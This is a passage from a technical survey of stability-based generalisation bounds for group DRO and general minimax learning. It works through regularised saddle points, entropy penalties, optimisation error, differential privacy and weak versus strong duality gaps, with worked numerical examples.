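where $m$ is the size of the smallest validation group, $r$ is the length of the interval for $\eta$, and a change of $\eta$ by one unit moves the trained parameters by at most $\rho$. It comes from uniform convergence over the trained models, which form a curve with one parameter however many parameters each model has. Shen and colleagues describe this cost as no worse than that of a dense grid, which holds for the order of magnitude but not for the constants. The last term alone exceeds $B$ unless every validation group has at least 400 examples. With two groups of 200, a union bound over a grid of 100 values would cost about $0.3B$, although the grid may miss the best value of $\eta$.

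### Whether the factor log G is necessary

The union bound allows for the groups' gaps being large on different samples. A short derivation from Dewasurendra's theorem shows that this can happen with a stable algorithm, so stability does not give a better general bound on the largest per-group gap. The learner in that theorem is $\gamma$-stable, and for large $n$ and any $p$ between 1 and $c_0n$ its gap reaches a threshold of order $\min\{B,\gamma p+B\sqrt{p/n}\}$ with probability at least $e^{-p}$.

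Let every input state its group, and train a separate copy of this learner on each group's $n$ examples. The combined model uses the copy that belongs to the input's group. Replacing an example affects only one copy, so the combination is $\gamma$-stable as well. Set $p=\log G$, which requires at least three groups and at most $e^{c_0n}$. Each group's gap then reaches the threshold with probability at least $1/G$. Since the groups are independent, the probability that none does is at most

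$$\Bigl(1-\frac1G\Bigr)^G\le\frac1e.$$

With probability at least $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, the largest per-group gap is therefore at least of order

$$\min\Bigl\{B,\ \gamma\log G+B\sqrt{\frac{\log G}{n}}\Bigr\}.$$

The same argument applies to small failure probabilities. With $p=\log(G/\delta)$, each group reaches the threshold with probability at least $\delta/G$, and some group does so with probability at least $1-e^{-\delta}>\delta/2$. The union bound is therefore optimal up to constants for the largest per-group gap, as long as $\log(G/\delta)\le c_0n$.

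In this construction, the gap in worst-group risk, $R-\hat R$, is instead the smallest of the $G$ group gaps. Dewasurendra's learner has population risk $B/2$ whatever sample it is trained on, so the worst-group risk of the combination is always $B/2$ and only the training maximum varies. A group with an unusually low training loss does not lower that maximum, because the other groups have higher losses.

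This changes if each copy instead predicts $B$ minus its former prediction, which makes the loss $B$ minus the former loss. The range, the stability and the population risk stay the same, but a rare sample now makes a group's training loss too high, and one such group is enough to raise the maximum. With probability at least $1-1/e$, $\hat R$ exceeds $R$ by the same order as above. The two-sided bound on the worst-group gap therefore needs its $\log G$ too.

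This direction is harmless because the training figure overstates the risk. The derivation does not show whether $\log G$ is necessary when the population risk exceeds the training risk. It is unnecessary for a fixed model, as shown earlier. For a trained model, the group with the highest population risk can change from sample to sample, and the union bound covers the case in which that group is often one whose training loss is misleadingly low. An example showing that $\log G$ is necessary would need a stable learner that tends to do worse on new data in such a group.

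### Randomised algorithms

So far the data have determined the model. Many training methods also use random numbers, for instance to set the initial parameters or to choose the order of the examples. Zhou and Bassily define argument stability for such algorithms as a bound on the average over these random numbers, called the seed below:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}\|\theta_S-\theta_{S'}\|_2\le\Delta.$$

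Their proof avoids this weaker form by applying the tail bound to the exact saddle point of a regularised objective, which the data determine. It then adds the distance from that point to the solver's approximate solution. If the solver returns an $\alpha$-approximate saddle point and the quadratic penalty on the model has strength $\mu$, that distance is at most $\sqrt{2\alpha/\mu}$, regardless of the steps the solver took. The noise they add to protect privacy contributes a separate term to the excess risk, equal to $L$ times the noise's expected length.

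For a general randomised algorithm, stability on average over the random seed does not give a high-probability bound on a single run. Suppose a simple rule classifies all inputs in 100 groups correctly. A learner picks one group at random and uses the memorising classifier described earlier on that group, with a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.5. It uses the simple rule on the other 99. Replacing an example matters only if the learner has picked that example's group, so the zero–one loss at any test point changes by at most 0.01 on average over the seed. However, the worst-group gap is 0.5 in every run.

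Average stability does control the loss averaged over seeds. With an $L$-Lipschitz loss, this average is an ordinary $L\Delta$-stable function of the data, so the group-by-group argument bounds the difference between the largest averaged population risk and the largest averaged training risk. The bound is meaningful for someone who trains a fresh model for each prediction. In the example, each group would then have an error of only 0.005. The bound gives little information about a model that someone trains once and keeps.

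A bound for a single run follows if stability holds for each seed separately. Suppose the seed is independent of the data and, for a fixed seed, replacing one example moves the parameters by at most $\Delta$. Each seed then defines a deterministic stable algorithm, so the argument applies to it. If seeds that violate this condition have total probability $\delta'$, they add at most $\delta'$ to the failure probability. Dewasurendra mentions two other approaches. Zhou and others (2023) assume that the stability parameter, which varies with the seed, has light tails. Yuan and Li (2022) raise the confidence level by subbagging, which combines models trained on random subsets of the data.

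Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one randomly chosen example at a time, shows how far the two forms of stability can differ. If it makes 10,000 draws with replacement from 10,000 examples, it uses each example once on average, but some several times. With about 99 per cent probability, it uses no example more than eight times. If each use of the replaced example can shift the final parameters by at most a fixed amount, the $\Delta$ that holds for nearly all seeds is eight times the average one. A single pass through the data in random order avoids this difference because it uses every example exactly once.

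## Regularised group DRO and where its stability comes from

The bounds for several groups take the stability parameter as given. Plain group DRO does not give a useful value for it, because replacing one example can change which group is the worst, and the model may then change a lot. Penalties on the model and on the group weights limit this change but introduce some bias.

### Ordinary regularised training

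With a single distribution, a convex $L$-Lipschitz loss and a convex set $\Theta$, the learner minimises

$$F_S(\theta)=\hat R(\theta)+\frac\mu2\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a fixed reference point, often zero. The penalty makes $F_S$ $\mu$-strongly convex, so at distance $a$ from its minimiser $F_S$ exceeds its minimum by at least $\mu a^2/2$.

Let $S$ contain the example $z$ where $S'$ contains $z'$, and let $a$ be the distance between the minimisers $\theta_S$ and $\theta_{S'}$. Applying strong convexity to both objectives and adding the results gives

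$$\mu a^2\le\bigl[F_S(\theta_{S'})-F_S(\theta_S)\bigr]+\bigl[F_{S'}(\theta_S)-F_{S'}(\theta_{S'})\bigr].$$

On the right, the penalty and the other $n-1$ losses cancel. What remains is the change in $\ell(\cdot\,;z)$ between the two minimisers, plus the change in $\ell(\cdot\,;z')$, divided by $n$. This is at most $2La/n$, so the argument stability is

$$\Delta\le\frac{2L}{n\mu}.$$

A larger $\mu$ makes the model more stable but pulls it towards $\theta_0$. If the comparison model $\theta^*$ lies within distance $r$ of $\theta_0$, the trained model's training risk exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by at most $\mu r^2/2$. With $\mu$ of order $L/(r\sqrt n)$, both this bound and $L\Delta$ are of order $Lr/\sqrt n$.

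No other algorithm can avoid this trade-off in high dimensions, as Bassily, Guzmán and Menart (2023), in *Differentially Private Algorithms for the Stochastic Saddle Point Problem with Optimal Rates*, prove with a linear loss. In their construction, $K=(r/\Delta)^2$ of the examples each point along a separate axis, with an arbitrary sign, and the remaining examples are zero. The best model in a ball of radius $r$ has a coordinate of size $\Delta$ on each of these axes, opposite to the sign of the example. Flipping one sign should therefore move the model by $2\Delta$, but a $\Delta$-stable algorithm can move it by only $\Delta$. On average over the signs, its training risk is at least

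$$\frac{Lr^2}{2n\Delta}$$

above the minimum. Regularised training has a bias of at most twice this amount. The construction needs $K$ to be smaller than both $n$ and $d$, so with few parameters the trade-off can be milder.

### A penalty on the model alone

Now let $\hat R$ be the worst-group training risk, with $n$ examples in each group, and keep the same penalty. Strong convexity still gives the first inequality, but the unchanged losses no longer cancel, because the maximum may fall on different groups before and after the replacement. All that remains is that replacing one example changes $\hat R(\theta)$ by at most $B/n$ at every $\theta$. The right side is then at most $2B/n$, and

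$$\Delta\le\sqrt{\frac{2B}{n\mu}}.$$

This shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for fixed $\mu$, whereas the bound for ordinary training shrinks like $1/n$.

The parameters can really move this far. Take two groups of a million examples, one parameter $\theta$ between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, $\theta_0=0$ and $\mu=0.001$. Almost every example has either the rising loss $1/2+\theta$ or the falling loss $1/2-\theta$, so $B=L=1$. Group 1 has 500,008 rising losses, 499,991 falling ones and one example whose loss is 0 for every $\theta$. Group 2 has 499,992 rising and 500,008 falling losses. The slopes almost balance within each group, and the training risks are

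$$\hat R_1(\theta)=\frac12+\frac{17\theta-1/2}{n},\qquad\hat R_2(\theta)=\frac12-\frac{16\theta}{n}.$$

The two lines cross at $\theta=1/66$, where the regularised objective has its minimum. Replacing the example of constant loss 0 by one of constant loss 1 changes the $-1/2$ in $\hat R_1$ to $+1/2$, which moves both the crossing and the minimum to $-1/66$. Replacing one example in two million therefore moves the parameter by 0.030, compared with an upper bound of 0.045. On a new example with a rising loss, the loss also changes by 0.030. In general, nearly balanced slopes can move the parameter by about $\sqrt{B/(n\mu)}$, so no proof could improve the bound by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$.

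### An entropy term on the group weights

In the weighted form of the problem, the same replacement raises the weight of group 1 at the saddle point from 3 to 94 per cent. Zhou and Bassily prevent such swings by rewarding the maximising side for spreading its weights. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_q\ \sum_gq_g\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac\mu2\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2+\nu H(q),\qquad H(q)=-\sum_gq_g\log q_g.$$

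The entropy $H(q)$ is 0 when one group has all the weight and $\log G$ when all groups have equal weight. For a given model, the best weights are proportional to $\exp(\hat R_g(\theta)/\nu)$, and inserting them replaces the maximum by the smooth function

$$\nu\log\sum_g\exp\bigl(\hat R_g(\theta)/\nu\bigr),$$

which lies between $\hat R(\theta)$ and $\hat R(\theta)+\nu\log G$. With two groups whose training losses are 0.30 and 0.29, the worse group gets 73 per cent of the weight at $\nu=0.01$ and more than 99.99 per cent at $\nu=0.001$.

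For a fixed model, replacing one example changes the ratio of two weights by a factor of at most $e^{B/(n\nu)}$. In the example with two groups and $\nu=0.001$, this factor is $e^{0.001}$. Both weights stay within 0.02 percentage points of one half, and the replacement moves the parameter by about 0.000008 instead of 0.030.

### Stability of the regularised saddle point

Zhou and Bassily take their stability bound from a lemma for general regularised saddle points in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Saddle Point Problems* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2020). The proof repeats the argument for ordinary training on both sides of the minimax problem.

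Write $F_S(\theta,q)$ for the regularised objective, and let $(\theta,q)$ and $(\theta',q')$ be the saddle points for $S$ and $S'$. Let $a=\|\theta-\theta'\|_2$ and $b=\sum_g|q_g-q'_g|$. The objective is $\mu$-strongly convex in the model. By Pinsker's inequality it is also $\nu$-strongly concave in the weights when one measures their distance by $b$. Since $\theta$ minimises $F_S(\cdot,q)$ and $q$ maximises $F_S(\theta,\cdot)$,

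$$F_S(\theta',q)-F_S(\theta,q')\ge\frac{\mu a^2+\nu b^2}{2}.$$

The same holds for $S'$ with the two saddle points exchanged. Adding the two inequalities leaves only the difference $D=F_S-F_{S'}$:

$$\mu a^2+\nu b^2\le D(\theta',q)-D(\theta,q').$$

Both penalties cancel in $D$, so their own slopes do not matter. This is essential for the entropy, whose slope is infinite where a weight is zero. If the replaced example belongs to group $g$, then $D(\theta,q)=q_g\bigl(\ell(\theta;z)-\ell(\theta;z')\bigr)/n$. Moving the model by $a$ changes this by at most $2La/n$, and moving the weights by $b$ changes it by at most $Bb/n$, for which the lemma allows $2Bb/n$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

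$$\mu a^2+\nu b^2\le\frac2n(La+Bb)\le\frac2n\sqrt{\frac{L^2}\mu+\frac{B^2}\nu}\ \sqrt{\mu a^2+\nu b^2}.$$

Dividing by the last root and solving for $a$ yields

$$\|\theta-\theta'\|_2\le\frac2n\left(\frac L\mu+\frac B{\sqrt{\mu\nu}}\right).$$

Zhou and Bassily state the bound with 3 in place of 2 to allow for a solver that finds the saddle point only approximately.

The term $L/\mu$ also appears in the bound for ordinary training. The term $B/\sqrt{\mu\nu}$ arises because the weights depend on the data. This second term grows without limit as $\nu$ approaches zero, but the bound for a model penalty alone holds for every $\nu$ and is tighter when $\nu$ is small. If $L/\mu$ is negligible, the entropy term starts to improve the guarantee when $\nu$ exceeds $2B/n$, which is twice the largest change that one example can make to a group's training loss.

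With $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $B=L=1$ and $\mu=\nu=0.001$, the bound with constant 3 is 0.006, compared with 0.045 from the model penalty alone. With the same penalties but 10,000 examples per group, it is the larger of the two, at 0.60 compared with 0.45. The two bounds are equal at about 18,000 examples per group.

The square root in $B/\sqrt{\mu\nu}$ reflects a restoring effect. When a group gains weight, the model moves to lower that group's loss, and the lower loss reduces the weight again. Shen and colleagues miss this effect because they bound the movement in two steps. In their proof, the replaced example shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $1/\eta$, and the shifted weights then move the model by an amount proportional to $1/\lambda$, which gives the product $1/(\lambda\eta)$ in their stability constant. For two groups of a million examples, with $L=1$, losses between $-1$ and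 1 (so $B=2$) and both penalties at 0.001, their constant is 2.8, but the loss can vary by at most 2.

The joint argument also works for their quadratic penalty on the weights, because a quadratic is strongly concave in the Euclidean distance and replacing an example changes only one coordinate of the gradient in $q$. The resulting bound is $(2L/n)(L/\lambda+B/\sqrt{\lambda\eta})$, or 0.006 in the same example, and it lacks their factor $\sqrt G$. The slower rate that follows from their constant therefore comes from the proof, not from the quadratic penalty.

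### The excess-risk bound term by term

Let $\hat\theta$ and $\hat q$ form the saddle point of Zhou and Bassily's objective. By definition, $F_S(\hat\theta,q)\le F_S(\theta^*,\hat q)$ for every $q$. Putting all of $q$ on the group with the largest training loss under $\hat\theta$ gives

$$\hat R(\hat\theta)\le\hat R(\theta^*)+\frac\mu2\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|_2^2+\nu\log G.$$

Two comparisons between training and population risk complete the bound. The stability argument, with its union over groups, covers $\hat\theta$, and Hoeffding's inequality covers the fixed model $\theta^*$. If $r$ is the distance from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$, the expected excess worst-group risk that Zhou and Bassily obtain is at most of order

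$$\mu r^2+\nu\log G+\left(\frac{L^2}{n\mu}+\frac{LB}{n\sqrt{\mu\nu}}\right)\log n\,\log(nG)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(nG)}n}.$$

These are the bias from the model penalty, the bias from the entropy term, the stability term and the sampling error. The penalties affect only the first three. For $L=B$, Zhou and Bassily choose

$$\mu=\frac Br\sqrt{\frac{\log n\,\log N}{n}},\qquad\nu=B\sqrt{\frac{\log n\,\log N}{n\log G}}.$$

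When $r$ and $B$ are constant, every term is then of order $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms. Since each group has $n=N/G$ examples, this is $\sqrt{G/N}$, which is also the order of the known lower bound. Earlier methods that came close to this rate made only one pass over the data. Any solver can minimise the regularised objective, and it can reuse the examples any number of times.

The formulas for $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the right order but do not predict actual values well. The table shows the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, with its proved constants and an exact saddle point, for ten groups of a million examples with $B=L=r=1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

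| Term | μ = 0.001, ν = 0.001 | μ = 0.072, ν = 0.009 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias from the model penalty | 0.0005 | 0.036 |
| Bias from the entropy term | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| Stability | 2.15 | 0.057 |
| Sampling error | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Total | 2.16 | 0.125 |

Penalties of $1/\sqrt n=0.001$ balance the terms if one ignores constants and logarithms, but the bound is then vacuous. Minimising the bound requires a model penalty 72 times as strong. That would introduce a bias of up to 0.057, mainly to offset the factor of 33 in the moment bound, and this factor may be far from the best constant. Validation data are a better basis for choosing the penalties.

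### Tuning without the entropy term

With a penalty on the model alone, the entropy bias disappears and the stability term becomes $L\sqrt{2B/(n\mu)}$. Balancing this against $\mu r^2/2$ gives

$$\mu=\left(\frac{2BL^2}{nr^4}\right)^{1/3},$$

and both terms are of order $n^{-1/3}$. For a million examples per group, with $B=L=r=1$ and logarithms ignored, the sum of bias and stability is 0.019. With the entropy term and the best penalties for ten groups it is 0.005.

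The slower rate is a weakness of this bound and does not show that the method generalises worse. In the two-group example, replacing one training point moves the parameter by 0.030. But the model has only one parameter, so uniform convergence keeps the generalisation gap at order $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever value the parameter takes.

Combining the two kinds of argument gives a better rate in any dimension. At the saddle point, $\hat\theta$ minimises an ordinary regularised objective, in which each group has the weight that $\hat q$ gives it. For weights chosen in advance, the minimiser has argument stability $2L/(n\mu)$. To allow for weights that depend on the data, one can take a union bound over a finite cover of the simplex. Changing the weights by a total of $\varepsilon$ moves the minimiser by at most $L\varepsilon/\mu$, so a cover at scale $1/n$ is fine enough,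 and the logarithm of its size is of order $G\log n$. For a fixed failure probability, the gap is then of order

$$\frac{L^2}{n\mu}\,G\log n+B\sqrt{\frac{G\log n}n}.$$

If $L$, $B$ and $r$ are constant and $\mu$ is of order $(L/r)\sqrt{G\log n/n}$, the excess worst-group risk is of order $\sqrt{G\log n/n}$. For a fixed number of groups, the method without the entropy term therefore achieves the rate $n^{-1/2}$ up to a logarithmic factor. The bound with the entropy term grows much more slowly with $G$, so it is stronger when there are many groups.

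### Optimisation error

A solver finds the saddle point only approximately. Zhou and Bassily call $(\tilde\theta,\tilde q)$ an $\alpha$-saddle point if $F_S(\tilde\theta,q)-F_S(\theta,\tilde q)\le\alpha$ for every model $\theta$ and all weights $q$. Then $\tilde\theta$ lies within $\sqrt{2\alpha/\mu}$ of the exact solution, so its worst-group risk is at most $L\sqrt{2\alpha/\mu}$ higher.

The square root makes the requirement severe. With $\mu=0.001$, a tolerance of one in a million still allows a distance of 0.045, as much as the entire stability bound without the entropy term. To keep the constant at 3, the tolerance must satisfy

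$$\alpha\le\frac{L^2}{8n^2\mu}+\frac{B^2}{8n^2\nu},$$

which is $2.5\times10^{-10}$ for a million examples per group and both penalties at 0.001.

Zhou and Bassily give a simple solver that computes the best weights for the current model, takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, and finally averages all the models it visited. After $T$ steps its tolerance is of order

$$\frac{\log T}{T}\left(\frac{L^2}\mu+\mu M^2\right),$$

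where $M$ is the diameter of $\Theta$. With constants set to one, the required tolerance would take about $10^{14}$ steps, and each step uses the whole dataset. The solver shows that the method runs in polynomial time, but nobody could use it at this scale with these penalties.

Faster solvers exist for the objective without penalties. ALEG, which Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024) present in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, occasionally computes the full gradient for every group. Between these passes it draws one random example per group and uses it to correct the stored gradient. The corrected gradient has much less noise than one computed from the random examples alone. For smooth, Lipschitz losses and convex group risks, the cost of reaching tolerance $\alpha$ is of order

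$$\frac{G\sqrt{n\log G}}\alpha,$$

where $n$ is the average group size. This improves on the previous best solver of this type by a factor of $\sqrt G$. Stochastic mirror descent, which uses random examples without such corrections, costs of order $G\log G/\alpha^2$. For ten groups of a million examples and $\alpha=0.0001$, with constants set to one, the costs are equivalent to about 15 passes through the data for ALEG and 230 for mirror descent.

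Yu and colleagues show that the tolerance $\alpha$ bounds how far the worst-group training risk exceeds its minimum. Under a uniform convergence bound, the optimisation error therefore adds $\alpha$ to the excess risk, which is negligible when $\alpha = 0.0001$. A stability bound needs the solution to be close to the exact minimiser in parameter space, which a small tolerance does not guarantee without a penalty on the model. Even if ALEG's rate carried over to the penalised objective, reaching a tolerance of $2.5\times10^{-10}$ would take about six million passes.

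### Differential privacy

Zhou and Bassily needed a stability bound because they wanted to train on sensitive records, such as medical or financial data, under differential privacy. If replacing one record moves the model by at most $\Delta$, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to $\Delta/\varepsilon$ hides the replacement, where a smaller privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The same $\Delta$ also bounds the generalisation gap.

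Adding the noise once, after a single round of training, would be expensive. With penalties of order $1/\sqrt n$, $\Delta$ is itself of order $1/\sqrt n$, and noise in $d$ dimensions has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}/\varepsilon$. Zhou and Bassily's algorithm instead works in $\log_2n$ rounds, each with fresh examples. Every round solves the regularised problem with the previous noisy model as its reference point $\theta_0$, doubles $\mu$, keeps $\nu$ fixed and adds less noise than the round before. Noise from an early round only displaces the next reference point, and its cost is $\mu$ times its squared length. As $\mu$ doubles, the squared length halves, so this cost stays the same from round to round, and only the small noise of the last round affects the final model directly. The excess worst-group risk is of order

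$$\sqrt{\frac GN}+\frac{G\sqrt d}{N\varepsilon}$$

up to logarithms, which is nearly optimal when each group has a dataset of fixed size. For ten groups of a million examples, 1,000 parameters and $\varepsilon=1$, the two terms are 0.001 and 0.00003. Privacy becomes the larger cost only above about a million parameters.

Privacy also provides stability by itself. For a loss in $[0,B]$, replacing one record changes the expected loss of a private algorithm at any test point by at most about $(e^\varepsilon-1)B$. This bound is $0.01B$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$, but at $\varepsilon=1$ it is $1.7B$, which is useless because the loss can never change by more than $B$. At common privacy levels, the stability of Zhou and Bassily's method therefore comes from the penalties. *Stability and Generalization of Differentially Private Minimax Problems* (2022) likewise derives its guarantees for private minimax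 training from argument stability.

Zhou and Bassily's result depends on the objective being linear in the group weights before the entropy term is added. Bassily, Guzmán and Menart (2024), in *Private Algorithms for Stochastic Saddle Points and Variational Inequalities*, reach the same rate in $n$, $d$ and $\varepsilon$ for convex–concave objectives without this restriction. They also work in rounds, but they double the penalties on both the model and the weights each round. Their algorithm needs at most about $n^{3/2}$ gradient evaluations. When both penalties have strength $\mu$, their stability lemma bounds the joint movement of the model and the weights by $2L'/(n\mu)$, where $L'$ is the Lipschitz constant of the objective in both arguments together. This bound has the same form as the one for ordinary regularised training.

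## Stability in general minimax problems

In group DRO the maximum is over only $G$ groups, whereas in other minimax problems it is over a continuum. A generative adversarial network, for example, trains an image generator against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Stability gives much weaker guarantees for some of these problems than for group DRO, and the guarantee also depends on how one measures the error.

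### Primal risk and two duality gaps

As before, $F(\theta,y)$ is the expectation of the loss $f(\theta,y;z)$, and the maximising side chooses $y$ from a convex set $Y$. Let $\hat F(\theta,y)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples. The primal risk of a model $\theta$ is the value of the primal function, $\Phi(\theta)=\max_{y\in Y}F(\theta,y)$, and $\hat\Phi$ is its empirical version. In group DRO, $y$ is the weight vector $q$, and $\Phi$ and $\hat\Phi$ are the worst-group risks $R$ and $\hat R$. An algorithm returns a pair $(\theta_S,y_S)$, and argument stability $\Delta$ now bounds how far the whole pair can move.

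The strong duality gap of the algorithm is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_yF(\theta_S,y)-\min_\theta F(\theta,y_S)\Bigr],$$

and the weak duality gap is

$$\max_y\mathbb{E}\,F(\theta_S,y)-\min_\theta\mathbb{E}\,F(\theta,y_S).$$

If $F$ has a saddle point, the strong gap is at least the expected excess primal risk. The weak gap never exceeds the strong gap, because its maximum and minimum do not adapt to the sample. In group DRO, the weak gap depends on $\max_g\mathbb{E}R_g(\theta_S)$ and the strong gap on $\mathbb{E}\max_gR_g(\theta_S)$. In the earlier example where one of 11 groups fails at random, these quantities are 1/11 and 1, respectively.

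Bassily, Guzmán and Menart show in *Differentially Private Algorithms for the Stochastic Saddle Point Problem with Optimal Rates* how far apart the weak and strong gaps can be. Their loss is $f(\theta,y;z)=\theta y$, where $\theta$, $y$ and the loss all lie in $[-1,1]$. The data are fair random signs. The algorithm splits the sample into two halves of odd size and sets $\theta_S$ to the majority sign in one half and $y_S$ to the majority sign in the other. Both outputs average to zero over random samples, so the weak gap is 0. But on every sample, the best reply to $\theta_S$ gives a loss of 1 and the best reply to $y_S$ gives a loss of $-1$, so the strong gap is 2.

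### Stability and the weak gap

The exchange argument for one distribution applies directly to the weak gap. For any $y$ fixed in advance, $f(\cdot,y;z)$ is an ordinary Lipschitz loss, so $\mathbb{E}F(\theta_S,y)$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}\hat F(\theta_S,y)$ by at most $L\Delta$. The same holds with the roles of $\theta$ and $y$ swapped. The weak gap is therefore at most the expected empirical gap plus $2L\Delta$.

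Zhang and colleagues, whose lemma gave the stability of the regularised saddle point, apply this idea to exact saddle points of $\hat F$. Such a point has no empirical gap. If the loss is $\mu_\theta$-strongly convex in $\theta$ and $\mu_y$-strongly concave in $y$, with Lipschitz constants $L_\theta$ and $L_y$, the weak gap is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{n}\left(\frac{L_\theta^2}{\mu_\theta}+\frac{L_y^2}{\mu_y}\right).$$

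The bound on the strong gap also requires smoothness and is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\ell^2/(\mu_\theta\mu_y)}$, where $\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. With 10,000 examples, $L_\theta=L_y=\ell=1$ and $\mu_\theta=\mu_y=0.1$, the bounds are 0.006 for the weak gap and 0.057 for the strong gap. If the loss is convex–concave but not strongly so, penalties of order $1/\sqrt n$ give a weak gap of order $1/\sqrt n$.

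The weak gap is enough when the comparison point does not depend on the sample. Zhang and colleagues use it when learning a decision policy from sampled state transitions. Their analysis compares the learned pair only with the true saddle point, which is fixed.

### The best response depends on the data

For the primal risk, let $y^*(\theta)$ be the maximising side's best response to $\theta$ under the population objective. Since $\hat\Phi(\theta_S)\ge\hat F(\theta_S,y^*(\theta_S))$,

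$$\Phi(\theta_S)-\hat\Phi(\theta_S)\le F(\theta_S,y^*(\theta_S))-\hat F(\theta_S,y^*(\theta_S)).$$

The right side is the ordinary generalisation gap of the pair $(\theta_S,y^*(\theta_S))$. Nobody computes the best response $y^*(\theta_S)$, but it is a function of the training data, and the exchange argument works only if it is stable too.

The primal generalisation gap of a stable saddle point can be much larger than its stability parameter. For example, let $z$ be $\pm1$ with equal probability and $f(\theta,y;z)=y(\theta-z)$, with $\theta$ and $y$ between $-1$ and $1$. The primal risks are $\Phi(\theta)=|\theta|$ on the population and $\hat\Phi(\theta)=|\theta-\bar z|$ on the training sample, where $\bar z$ is the sample mean. The pair $(\bar z,0)$ is a saddle point of the training objective, and replacing one example moves it by at most $2/n$. Its training primal risk is 0, but its expected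 population primal risk is $\mathbb{E}|\bar z|\approx0.80/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples, that is 0.008, forty times the stability parameter $2/n=0.0002$. The gap arises because the maximising $y$ in the population objective at $\theta=\bar z$ is the sign of $\bar z$, so it always matches the direction of the sampling error.

Strong concavity limits how fast the best response can move. If $F$ is $\rho$-strongly concave in $y$ and its gradient is $\ell$-Lipschitz, then

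$$\|y^*(\theta)-y^*(\theta')\|_2\le\frac\ell\rho\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_2.$$

With this inequality, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, bound the expected gap in primal risk by $(1+\ell/\rho)L\Delta$. They also prove a high-probability bound of order

$$\frac\ell\rho\,L\Delta\,\log n\,\log\frac1\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}.$$

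Their theorem states the condition as uniform stability, but their explanation requires argument stability, which bounds how far the best response moves. For a deterministic algorithm, the pair $(\theta_S,y^*(\theta_S))$ is an ordinary stable function of the data, so the 2026 bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also applies to it and removes the factor $\log n$.

The group DRO objective is linear in the weights, so $\rho=0$, and the best response jumps from one group to another when their risks cross. Adding a quadratic penalty of strength $\rho$ on the weights would introduce a bias of order $\rho$. With $\Delta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, the bound above is then of order $1/(\rho\sqrt n)$, and balancing the two terms gives a total error of order $n^{-1/4}$.

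### Two bounds without strong concavity

Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, replace the exact best response with an approximate one that moves less. Starting from $y=0$, they take $s$ steps of gradient ascent on the population objective for the given $\theta$. For a smooth concave objective, the result is within $\ell C^2/s$ of the maximum, where $C$ is the largest distance from the start to the nearest best response. Moving $\theta$ by $\Delta$ moves the result by at most $s\Delta$, if one uses the same $\ell$ for all parts of the gradient. The expected primal gap is therefore at most

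$$L\Delta+sL\Delta+\frac{\ell C^2}s.$$

More steps bring the response closer to the maximum but make it less stable. The best choice is $s=C\sqrt{\ell/(L\Delta)}$, which gives

$$L\Delta+2C\sqrt{L\ell\Delta}.$$

With $L=\ell=C=1$ and $\Delta=0.001$, this gives about 32 steps and a bound of 0.064. The ascent steps are used only in the proof, so the bound holds for any stable algorithm. It does not require convexity in $\theta$. For convex–concave problems, applying the same argument to both the minimisation and the maximisation gives a bound, also proportional to $\sqrt\Delta$, on the difference between the strong gap and its empirical version.

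Bassily and colleagues need no smoothness, because they compare the output with its average over samples. If one reveals the training examples one at a time, each moves the expected output by at most $\Delta$. These movements are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add up, and a deterministic algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_S-\bar\theta\|_2^2\le n\Delta^2,\qquad\bar\theta=\mathbb{E}\,\theta_S.$$

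Since $\bar\theta$ is a fixed model, its training primal risk is on average at least its population value. Both primal risks are $L$-Lipschitz, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(\theta_S)\le\Phi(\bar\theta)+L\sqrt n\,\Delta\le\mathbb{E}\,\hat\Phi(\bar\theta)+L\sqrt n\,\Delta\le\mathbb{E}\,\hat\Phi(\theta_S)+2L\sqrt n\,\Delta.$$

Bassily and colleagues state the result for the duality gaps. In their version, the strong gap exceeds the weak gap by at most $L\tau$, where $\tau$ is the root-mean-square distance of the output pair from its average, and $\tau\le\sqrt n\,\Delta$. But the Lipschitz constant they give for the gap function is $\sqrt2L$, so the bound should be $\sqrt2L\tau$.

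Randomised algorithms need a separate bound on $\tau$. An algorithm that ignores the data and returns two random signs has $\Delta=0$, but its two gaps differ by 2 in the example with $f=\theta y$.

In the example with $f=y(\theta-z)$, where $\Delta=2/n$, both bounds are of order $1/\sqrt n$. This is the true order of the gap, so neither bound's order can be improved when $\Delta$ is about $1/n$. At $\Delta=1/\sqrt n$, a typical value for regularised convex problems, the bound with smoothness is of order $n^{-1/4}$, but the bound without it does not shrink as $n$ grows. Bassily and colleagues left open the best possible bound for the strong gap.

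### A finite set of choices

With finitely many groups, there is no need to bound how far the best response moves. The worst mixture is always one of $G$ corners that are known before the data arrive, so a union bound over the groups covers whichever corner is worst on the sample. The stability term in the resulting bound is of order $L\Delta\log(G/\delta)$.

The example with $f=y(\theta-z)$ is consistent with this. Its maximum is always at $y=1$ or $y=-1$, so it has two corners. The gap of $0.80/\sqrt n$ comes from the sampling error, which does not depend on $\Delta$.

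The same reasoning strengthens a result of Zhang and colleagues on two-player games with random payoffs between $-1$ and $1$. They estimate an equilibrium from $n$ sampled payoff tables and bound what either player could gain on average by a deviation fixed in advance. They describe this as an approximate equilibrium with high probability, which is a claim about the strong gap that their theorem does not prove. A union bound over the table does prove it. If the players have $N_1$ and $N_2$ moves, every average payoff is within

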